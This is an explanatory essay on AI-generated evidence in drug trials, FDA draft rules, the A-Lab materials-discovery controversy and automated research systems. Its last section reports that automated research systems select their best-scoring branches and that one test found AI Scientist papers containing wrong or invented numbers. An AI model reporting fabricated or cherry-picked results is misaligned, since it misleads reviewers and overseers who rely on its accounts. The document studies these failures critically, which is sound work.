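A fully synthetic trial has to generate both a realistic picture of how patients usually fare and their responses to the drug. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested whether models that predict trial results have learned anything about the treatments. Koyun collected completed phase 2 and 3 trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and calculated how each treatment arm differed from its comparison arm on the trial's main outcome. This produced a final set of 9,996 differences from 7,207 trials. Koyun used results posted before 2023 for training and later ones for testing.

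A model can do well at this without knowing anything about the drug. It can learn, for example, how much a given outcome usually changes in a given disease, or how results differ when the comparison is a placebo instead of another active drug. Koyun therefore ran each model in two versions. One had the full description of the trial. The other had no field that identified the treatment: it lacked the names, types and descriptions of the treatments, the labels and descriptions of the trial's arms, and the titles and descriptions of the groups in the posted results. It still had the outcome, disease, eligibility rules, design, patient population and type of comparison.

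Koyun's measure, "interventional skill", compares the errors of the two versions:

interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it withheld)

A score of zero means identifying the treatment made no difference. The table gives results for 878 test comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The two middle columns show how much of the squared error each version removed, compared with predicting the same average effect for every trial.

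| Model | Treatment withheld | Treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The registry-trained model, a conventional statistical learner, removed a fifth of the error when shown the treatment, but it did better without that information, so the reduction alone doesn't show that it predicts treatment effects. Koyun attributes most of the model's negative score to how it encodes text. Other designs scored between −0.05 and −0.01, which suggests that the model gained nothing from the drug's identity, rather than that the information did harm. Random variation in the trials can't explain the result, because a score as high as 0.87 was possible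 despite it. Earlier trials of the same drug in the training data didn't help either.

The language models interpreted the trial descriptions using pharmacology learned in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 clearly used the drug's identity. When Koyun swapped the two arms, the model's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. When Koyun substituted an irrelevant drug, such as an allergy pill in a heart trial, its predictions were worse than when no drug was named. But about four-fifths of its accuracy remained when the treatment was hidden. Its predictions were also overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true result only 70% of the time.

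Interventional skill understates how much the models use the treatment, because the text still contains clues to the drug after its name is hidden. Haiku guessed the drug's class correctly from that text 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. The language models may also have seen some of the trials' results during training, which could inflate the figures. Koyun could test this only with Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama scored 0.01 on these, but the interval ran from −0.10 to 0.12, too wide to settle the question.

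Koyun's check is a form of outcome-only evaluation because it requires only a second run with the treatment hidden. Ordinary accuracy scores don't include that comparison, and without it all four models would seem to predict treatment effects.

The result matters less for virtual controls, which represent patients who did not get the new drug, because a model can generate them without knowing what the drug does. Koyun still warns against using registry-trained models to replace or shrink control arms. A side result supports the warning, since even the better version of the registry-trained model removed only about a quarter of the error when predicting the event rate in a single arm. But the registry holds averages for whole trials, and a model trained on individual patient records might do much better.

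### A leukaemia trial with a generated control arm

Cancer researchers have reason to want generated controls because treatments increasingly target small genetic subgroups, and trials compete for the same few patients. The Dresden leukaemia specialists Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke point out in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that every patient in one trial's control arm is unavailable for another trial's treatment arm. In *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* (2024), the Dresden group had generated patients from the records of 1,606 real ones. The group and its colleagues then tried to replace an actual control arm with generated patients.

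The SORAML trial, published in 2015, randomly assigned patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to sorafenib or a placebo on top of standard therapy. In a preprint of July 2026, Kakularam and colleagues adapted an AI model to data on 1,377 patients from earlier trials and a registry. They discarded SORAML's placebo arm and matched generated patients to the 134 who had received sorafenib. In a revision of their paper, Yang and colleagues give the preprint's results as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients in the two arms died, relapsed or failed treatment. The ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.87) with the real placebo arm and 0.66 (0.48 to 0.90) with the generated one.

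This is a success, because a badly wrong generator would probably have missed by much more. But the closeness of the match adds little further evidence that the generator is accurate. The real placebo arm was a limited sample, and judging by the width of the trial's own interval, chance in that arm alone typically moves the ratio by about 11%. A perfect generator could easily have produced anything from 0.57 to 0.71, so a difference of only 0.02 is partly luck.

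Like the breast-imaging team, Kakularam and colleagues knew the answer in advance, and a learned patient model has fewer parts that anyone can check separately. The next trial would have no placebo arm to compare with. The error in a generated control arm is the gap between the outcomes the model predicts and those the trial's own patients would have had without the drug. This gap can grow if standard care improves after the training data end, if doctors measure the outcome differently, or if the new patients differ in ways nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues note that a trial with no control patients cannot measure the gap, and that the reported interval leaves out the generator's uncertainty. They class the result as exploratory and say that fixing the analysis in advance would not be enough to change that.

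Replicating one known result thus shows that the method can work in a disease with plentiful records and a fairly stable standard treatment. Establishing how often it works would require replicating many trials, with the methods fixed beforehand and every failure reported. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did something similar with real patients, using insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials and registering every protocol before the analysis. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials. In a later breakdown, the correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest, a difference that one selected success would not have revealed.

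Selective reporting is also a danger within a single trial, because a sponsor could generate many control cohorts and submit the one whose patients fare worst. Eckardt and colleagues warn of this and propose that an independent third party generate the cohort and withhold it from investigators and sponsors until all the treated patients' data are in. That would prevent cherry-picking, but it would not correct a generator that produces inaccurate data for today's patients.

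Researchers can check for that error by keeping a smaller randomised control arm alongside the outside data. When researchers added real patients from an insurance database to DEVOTE, a diabetes trial with 7,637 participants, simple pooling reversed the direction of the estimated effect at two years. They could detect the error because the trial still had both randomised arms. Yang and colleagues would accept such a design as primary evidence if the sponsor set a rule in advance limiting how far the outside data could bias the result.

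In rare diseases, even a small control arm may be impossible. One review of selected fields found 45 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2019 that relied on real control patients from outside the trial, and 80% of those approvals were for rare diseases. A model that generates patients would have few records of a rare disease to train on, and Eckardt and colleagues say that a model cannot create a group of patients it has hardly seen. As of August 2026, they knew of no regulatory framework for trials with synthetic controls.

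## The FDA's draft rules for evidence produced by AI

In January 2025 the FDA drafted general rules for AI that produces evidence about a drug. The agency has long inspected how companies produce their evidence, including evidence from animal testing since the 1970s, when it discovered that a laboratory that ran more than a third of the country's private safety tests had been inventing data.

### The laboratory that made up its numbers

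Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for chemical companies, drug companies and government agencies. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) describes its work for Monsanto on PCBs, industrial chemicals that had turned up in wildlife and people around the world. Loose rats chewed the feet off caged ones. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. An assistant later testified that when the laboratory had no body weights for part of a study, the toxicologist in charge made up numbers for the report. In 1975 the laboratory's draft described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the laboratory made the change.

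The finished reports looked rigorous. The FDA grew suspicious in 1976 because the data in one study were inconsistent, so a more careful forger might have escaped notice for longer. A grand jury indicted four men in 1981, and a federal court convicted three of them in 1983. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, but their account relies mainly on court records and company documents.

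RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history from an association of research-quality professionals, reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories. The agency responded with the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in June 1979. A laboratory must write a protocol for each study, put a named director in charge and have a separate quality assurance unit monitor the work. It must keep the protocol, the specimens, the final report and the raw data, meaning the original worksheets and notes needed to reconstruct the report. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. FDA inspectors may examine the laboratory and copy its records, and the agency will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses an inspection.

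Under these rules, a laboratory has to show the source of each rat's recorded weight, but nobody has to explain how the chemists thought of the compound. AI complicates this because a company that replaces a rat study with a prediction has no cages or worksheets to inspect. The FDA lists a reduction in animal studies among the possible benefits of AI.

### Seven steps for judging a model

The FDA's 2025 draft sets out what the agency would want to see instead. It contains recommendations, which companies may meet in other ways, arranged in seven steps:

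1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The first three steps adapt the ASME standard for simulations of medical devices, which engineers wrote for physics-based models like the one in VICTRE. When describing the context of use, a company should say whether other evidence will help answer the same question. Model risk combines a rating of model influence, which is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and a rating of decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. A very accurate model can therefore carry high risk if it is the only evidence used to answer a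 question on which lives depend.

The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. Some participants turned out to be at low risk, and the company would like to send such people home. The question is which participants are at low risk (step 1). A model will predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its prediction alone will determine who goes home (step 2). The model risk is high (step 3) because the model has a high influence on the decision and the consequence of an error is also high, since someone could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

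Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the right fill volume. An error would again have serious consequences, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. This second check lowers the model's influence and reduces the model risk to medium.

The FDA stops both examples at step 3 because the appropriate checks depend on the details of each drug programme. The Drug A example might continue as follows, with invented numbers.

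In step 4, the company describes the model's inputs, structure and training. The earlier trials provide good reference measurements because hospital staff watched every participant and know who had the reaction. The company trains the model on some of those trials and reserves another, with 600 participants, for testing. The company and the FDA agree that the reaction rate among people the model classifies as low-risk must be below 1 in 200, with 95% confidence.

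In step 5, the model labels 400 of the 600 as low-risk, and none of them had the reaction. This looks like a perfect score, but it isn't enough. If the true rate were 0.75%, the chance of seeing no reactions among 400 people would still be

(1 − 0.0075)^400 ≈ 0.05

so the test cannot rule out a rate of about 1 in 133. Meeting the target would take about 600 low-risk participants without a single reaction. The company reports the shortfall in step 6. It also discloses that it dropped one blood test from the model because a hospital had not recorded it.

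If a model falls short at step 7, the FDA suggests that the company can add other evidence, collect more data or test more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. In this example, the company might have a doctor examine each low-risk participant before discharge. The consequence of an error would be as serious as before, but the decision would no longer depend on the model alone, so the model risk might fall to medium.

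These steps deal fairly well with two of the conditions for informative evidence. The FDA wants companies to compare predictions with observed data, and to keep those data separate from the data used to build the model. It is less direct about selective reporting. A company that tried twenty versions of the model on the same 600 participants and kept the best would arguably have to disclose this, because the FDA asks about any overlap between development and test data. But its list of suggested disclosures does not include the number of versions tested.

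### A model that both finds the drug and tests it

The draft excludes AI used for drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company more efficient, for instance by helping to write its application, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. The FDA therefore examines how a company produced its evidence, but not how it found the drug.

The FDA can ask for details of a model's architecture, training data and even learning rate. The product under review is still the drug, and the model is an instrument that produces evidence about it, much as a rat study would. The more the FDA relies on the model, the more it wants to know about how developers built it.

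Drug discovery is harder to separate from the evidence for a drug's safety when a company uses one model for both. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 10,000 molecules for toxicity, develops only those predicted to be safe, and then submits the same prediction as evidence that the chosen molecule is safe. Every molecule that reaches the FDA will have a favourable prediction, including the toxic ones that the model missed, so the second use of the prediction adds nothing to the first. An evaluator would have to know how the company chose the molecule to notice this problem. The FDA could reasonably leave discovery outside its rules and still ask whether the model that produced the evidence had also selected the drug.

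### What an expensive trial deters

Good records help an evaluator recognise bad evidence. The cost of a trial can also discourage companies from seeking approval for bad drugs at all. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat a clinical trial as a bet. A company with a worthless drug pays for the trial and has a small chance of approval by luck. The bet is worth making only if that chance, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost. The regulator can therefore deter such companies by keeping

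chance of false approval < cost of the evidence / profit from approval

Suppose a company has a worthless drug with a 5% chance of approval, and approval is worth $1 billion, so the chance is worth $50 million. If the regulator requires an $80 million trial, the company expects to lose $30 million and will not apply. If a $1 million simulation is enough, the company expects to gain $49 million. To deter it from applying with a simulation, the regulator would have to cut the chance of false approval from 5% to below 0.1%.

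Which drugs reach patients depends heavily on which companies apply. Bates and colleagues consider a market with 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and a test that passes 5% of the worthless drugs and 80% of the effective ones. If every company applies, 56% of the approved drugs are worthless. If the cost of applying deters the companies with worthless drugs, all of the approved drugs are effective.

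The argument depends on several assumptions. The company knows that its drug is worthless and cares only about expected profit. It pays the full cost before seeing any results, and it reports them honestly. The regulator knows the cost and the profit, and commits to its rule in advance. The company faces no lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. A company that dislikes risk is easier to deter, and lawsuits would deter it further. Real companies are rarely certain that a drug is worthless, but *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) derives the same threshold for companies with only private beliefs about their drugs. The assumption of honesty matters more, because a laboratory like Industrial Bio-Test can sell a company a favourable result and so remove the risk of a failed trial.

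Simulation mainly undermines the assumption that the company pays before it sees the result. A company can run a simulation privately, look at the result, and then decide whether to go further or try again. Tetenov points out in a set of lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), that if one trial is a losing bet, a series of trials is too, because the company pays for each one. With a 5% chance per attempt, a worthless drug needs 20 independent attempts on average to pass. Those attempts would cost $1.6 billion as trials, which is more than the approval is worth, but only $20 million as simulations. Repeating a simulation unchanged will often give much the same answer, so in practice the company would have to vary its assumptions.

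Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a related conclusion about corrections such as Bonferroni's in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. In their model, a regulator needs no correction if costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses tested, and the full correction if all costs are fixed. A simulation is much closer to the fixed-cost case, since most of the expense is in building it.

### Is the deterrent real?

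A 5% chance of false approval is looser than the FDA's usual standard. The agency typically expects two successful trials, and a placebo would succeed in both only 0.0625% of the time. Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's practice, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns show the expected gain for different profits from approval.

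| Rule for approval | Chance a placebo passes | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial succeeds at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual rule deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. If a $1 million simulation replaced the trials and the chances of passing stayed the same, bluffing would be unprofitable in only one of the nine cases. That case is the usual rule with a $1 billion drug, where bluffing would lose less than $0.4 million.

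Tetenov is less worried about current standards. Dividing an average cost of $119.2 million for late-stage trials by an average profit of $802 million gives a threshold of about 15%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the threshold is 2.7%. Bates and colleagues assume a cheaper trial because a bluffing company would choose a small one.

According to a critique in The Cancer Letter, another estimate of this kind ignores the earlier stages of testing. In the critique's example, a company starts with 400 ineffective drugs, spends $1.8 billion on the 360 that fail in mid-stage trials, and then spends $880 million on 40 late-stage trials to get one drug to market. Regulators also see much more than a single p-value. This is a strong objection to the idea that companies are already gaming drug approval with placebos. It is less reassuring about simulation, because it relies on the cost of the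 earlier trials, and simulations could replace some of those too.

Bates and colleagues propose tying the profit a company may earn to the strength of its evidence, measured by an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the drug is worthless and can grow large when the drug works. If the permitted profit is the cost of the evidence multiplied by the e-value, a company cannot expect to earn more from a worthless drug than it spent on the evidence. To earn $1 billion from a $1 million simulation, it would need an e-value of 1,000. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to companies that watch the evidence accumulate and stop when they like. A worthless drug has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching an e-value of 1,000, however often the company looks, but only if the calculation includes all the data.

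The FDA does not cap drug profits, so the scheme is still theoretical, but the inequality behind it would help a regulator decide how strict to be. In the FDA's draft, model risk depends on influence and consequence, and neither rating reflects how cheaply the company could have produced the evidence. Another attempt might cost a thousand times more with one model than with another that has the same rating.

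### Complaints about vagueness and burden

Before the draft existed, companies asked the FDA to clarify how to apply a risk-based approach and how much documentation to provide, according to the agency's slides on responses to its 2023 discussion paper. The draft provides only some of this detail, because its examples stop just before the step where a company must decide which tests to run.

Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft at the FDA and now advises drug companies at the research contractor Parexel, thinks companies are reading the draft as more burdensome than it is. Fakhouri told Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, that the agency left the wording open so that companies could choose their own methods. Many fear inspection, however, and choose the most cautious reading. Fakhouri gives the example of a company that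 uses Claude to translate code from one programming language to another. Under FDA guidance from 2002, its lawyers may want proof that the tool works replicably, which Fakhouri considers senseless for a tool whose output varies. The company could more usefully run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results, which would be an outcome-only evaluation of the translation.

The FDA responds to the complaint about burden by saying that the paperwork should match the risk. It may request minimal information about some low-risk models, and in some cases a company can keep its report on file for inspectors instead of submitting it. In response to the complaint about vagueness, the agency encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early, which helps those companies but does little for others with the same question. Fakhouri has an interest both in defending the draft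 and in selling advice about it, but he agrees with the critics that the FDA should publish more worked cases. The agency should have plenty to draw on, since RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports Fakhouri's count of more than 800 drug submissions with AI components since 2016.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as principles that companies "can consider", so they are no more binding than the draft.

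At the end of June 2026, that page still called the 2025 guidance a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by mid-November. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", but its main page on the subject still directs drug companies to the same place. In July, PharmaVoice reported that departures among the agency's leaders had not changed its policy on companies' use of AI. Fakhouri told it that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year.

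## A robotic laboratory that reported 41 new materials

Machine-generated evidence can mislead even when every measurement is real. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders and measures them with X-rays, and software infers from the measurements what the robots have made. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the published measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new.

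The developers wanted to clear a backlog of predicted materials. According to *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, AI has identified millions of stable crystal structures, but people have made only several hundred of them. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) states that the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human.

### From a predicted crystal to a verdict

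In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals. They looked for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of crystals people have made. They then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers, and compounds likely to react with air. Of the 146 that remained, they chose 58 whose ingredients were readily available.

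For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five new ones by analogy with similar known materials, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program used the reactions observed so far to suggest a better recipe. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and the team reported that 37% of them produced their targets.

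### How a good fit can be wrong

A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms repeated over and over. X-rays scattered by the repeating layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, so a plot of intensity against angle has a series of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the size and symmetry of the repeating unit. Their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

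A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, which reduces a three-dimensional structure to a single row of peaks. Different structures can produce the same row. Chemists therefore work by proposal and comparison, in a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The analyst proposes a structure, calculates its pattern and adjusts details such as the size of the unit until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

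R_wp = √[ Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

where the sums run over all the angles and w gives more weight to more reliable readings.

A low score means that the proposed structure could have produced the pattern. Another structure might have produced it too, and the score doesn't distinguish important mismatches from trivial ones. Suppose a pattern has three main peaks with heights of 100, 80 and 60, and the proposed structure should also produce a peak of 5 that the measurement lacks. If each peak counts as one reading with equal weight, R_wp is 5/√(100² + 80² + 60²), or about 3.5%. The score is the same if the first main peak is calculated 3 too high and the second 4 too low, perhaps because the grains settled unevenly in the holder, since √(3² + 4²) is also 5. The errors from uneven grains hardly matter, but the missing peak may rule the structure out.

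At the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns proposed which compounds were in the sample, and a second program did the fitting. According to their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues rewarded the fitting program for lowering R_wp. They trained it on eight patterns from a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds. It got the proportions about right, but many of the A-Lab's own products were much more complicated than these mixtures.

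The team also had no measured patterns for the targets, because it believed that nobody had made most of them. It calculated the patterns from the predicted structures, so the reference for each target was itself machine-generated.

### Predicted order and real disorder

In many crystals, two elements share the same kind of site. Magnesium and nickel atoms in an oxide, for example, can follow a fixed pattern or fill the sites at random. Chemists call the first arrangement ordered and the second disordered. The two can differ in magnetic and electrical properties.

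The calculations behind the Materials Project put a whole atom at each site and can't easily represent a site that is one-quarter nickel, so the database contains only ordered structures. When chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, an ordered version can look like a material that nobody has made.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained afterwards by reheating samples or using higher temperatures. Seven of the 43 made up less than half of their samples. The critics found errors in 35 of the other 36, often more than one per compound:

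| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to identify the sample | 18 |
| The fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The barium zirconium tin oxide Ba₂ZrSnO₆ illustrates the first error. The A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman's team accounted for all the obvious peaks with unreacted starting materials and two known oxides, which made up 44% and 21% of the sample.

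The second error came from a step the A-Lab team had disclosed. When the predicted structure fitted badly and the team suspected disorder, it tried a disordered version and still counted a good fit as a success. The critics found that in most of these cases the disordered version was already known.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two later additions, shows how much a pattern can reveal about disorder. The predicted ordered structure should produce a peak near 21°, and the measured pattern has none. The size of the repeating unit points to a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and in mixtures the width changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The fitted width was 4.203, which implies a nickel share of

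(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The recipe called for 0.25. The team had made the intended composition, but chemists had studied these mixtures for many years.

Other X-ray patterns could not show whether a compound was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish them, and the ordered and disordered forms of a lead oxide containing both have almost identical patterns. In the 1980s, chemists had already reported the disordered form and four similar compounds on the A-Lab's list. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the peak that would have revealed order lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

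Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other researchers had published all three between 2021 and 2023, so the critics counted no new materials. That is slightly harsh on the A-Lab team, because the other researchers' report of one material, a calcium iron phosphate, appeared only after the team had submitted its paper.

The inflated count came largely from a mistake shared by the prediction and the test. The calculations assumed that the atoms would be ordered, and the software looked for the resulting structures but couldn't reliably distinguish them from related disordered ones. A powder that had failed to order could therefore pass as the predicted material. Selective reporting doesn't explain the inflated count, since the team disclosed the number of recipes and listed all 17 failed targets.

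### The reply and the correction

The chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London raised the first objections on X soon after publication, then wrote the critique with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data. Ceder had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. This evidence could not settle the dispute about order, because a compound's ordered and disordered forms have the same ingredients.

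*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. The A-Lab team had refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the results. The team confirmed 36 compounds, found the evidence for four inconclusive and removed one target that it had mistakenly included in the training data. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critics' table. The correction lowered the success rate from 71% (41 of 58 targets) to 63% (36 of 57). The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

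The critics were largely right about novelty. Szymanski and colleagues say that readers misinterpreted the original claim, and that they meant the materials were new to the platform and "not necessarily new to science". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which the team wrote that, to its knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

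The two sides still disagree widely about how many targets the A-Lab made, partly because they define success differently. In the corrected paper, the A-Lab team counts a disordered or partly disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics do not. The team also states that the data for each of the 36 cannot be fitted satisfactorily without the target, though many samples contain prominent by-products. Unlike the critics, the team had the original data, so its count deserves some weight as a count of compounds made, though no longer as a count of discoveries.

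### The same mistake in 2025

The correction changed the paper's claims more than it changed the laboratory. People did the new fits as an external check, and the A-Lab did not use them in its decisions. Szymanski and colleagues say the next generation of such laboratories would benefit from software that handles impurities better and from further techniques such as electron microscopy. In April 2026, Helix (2026), a magazine at Northwestern University, still described the A-Lab as "human-free".

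A similar error appeared in work on MatterGen, a generative model that proposes new crystals. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers presented the model and reported making one of its predictions, a tantalum chromium oxide. They knew that disorder was a problem and described their sample as disordered. But Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, matched the sample's structure to a compound first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference data the researchers had used to check whether predictions were new.

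Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray pattern, starting from the known compound, and got a closer match than the original fit, which had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate. The new fit put tantalum at 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted 33%. Juelsholt cautions that 43% could be wrong too, because the Microsoft team did not describe its X-ray instrument. Chemists also disagree about whether changing the proportions of a familiar mixture makes a new material.

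Such errors can spread through the databases. Helix describes how researchers add newly made crystals to the Materials Project, where they become training data for later models. Juelsholt found that the database listed a tantalum chromium oxide as experimentally verified with a structure the compound does not have at that composition.

### With only the count to go on

The critics found the A-Lab's errors without visiting the laboratory or repeating a synthesis. They didn't have the raw measurements, so they took the data from graphs in the supplement. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the values by adding the plotted mismatch to the fitted curve. They then ran the same fitting software as the A-Lab with known compounds from the crystal database. They could recheck the conclusions from the graphs, much as a reviewer can use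 a trace log to recheck the conclusions of a research system that works only in software.

A reader who had only the count could have found the success rate surprisingly high, but could not have identified a single error. Each further kind of evidence would have made more of the errors detectable:

| Evidence available | What a critic could find |
|---|---|
| The count, 41 of 58 | No specific error |
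| The list of formulas | Compositions that other chemists had already reported |
| The fit scores | Some of the worst fits |
| The plotted patterns | Unexplained peaks, missing peaks and better matches with known compounds |
| The structure files | Fits that used a different structure from the predicted one |
| The powders | Chemical composition, and in some cases order that X-rays cannot detect |

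The critics had little need to know how the robots worked or why the software chose a recipe, but the recipe itself sometimes helped to identify the product. For one target, a potassium manganese oxide, the A-Lab had heated the sample to 1,000°C. A known compound of the same elements forms above 800°C, so it was a likely explanation for the sample's X-ray diffraction pattern.

The paper had passed peer review, and the errors became public only after a specialist looked closely at X-ray patterns that were already available. The original X-ray data are not enough to settle the results for the four compounds that the A-Lab team now calls inconclusive, so someone would have to test the powders by another method.

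## Papers written by automated research systems

The A-Lab's critics could recheck its conclusions because the supplement to the original paper included plots of its X-ray measurements. A research system that works only in software can run dozens of experiments and write a fluent paper about a few of them without giving readers comparable evidence to check. Most such systems study machine learning because its experiments are programs that a computer can run unattended.

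### From an idea to a manuscript

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it works. A language model proposes research ideas and discards those that closely resemble published work. The newer version then explores experiments as a branching tree. For each branch, it writes a plan and a program, runs the program and plots the results. If the program crashes or another model flags the plots as misleading, the system marks the branch as faulty and may try to repair it.

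The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and testing what each component contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch, and the next stage starts from that branch alone. A model then writes the paper from the notes and plots. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

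The manuscript is therefore a selected summary of what the system ran, even if every number in it is accurate. Human researchers also drop dead ends, as any search for a working method must. Selection misleads when the system picks a branch for its score and then reports that same score as the finding, because the best of many attempts looks better than it is, as in the earlier example of twenty tries at a worthless product.

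People can add another layer of selection. With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They did not edit the papers, but they had selected the most promising outputs at each stage. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team then withdrew it as planned. The success rate of one in three applies only to the selected papers, and the system's usual output was presumably worse.

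Automated research systems can also report inaccurate numbers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test of The AI Scientist in which coding errors stopped five of 12 experiments. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

### Four faults in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four faults that can go unnoticed in a finished paper. They invented a task for the test, because the language models might have seen a well-known dataset in training and remembered the answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For example, the rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth shape is red, the number of squares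 is even and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples, and then write a paper about it.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and keep the test set for one final measurement.

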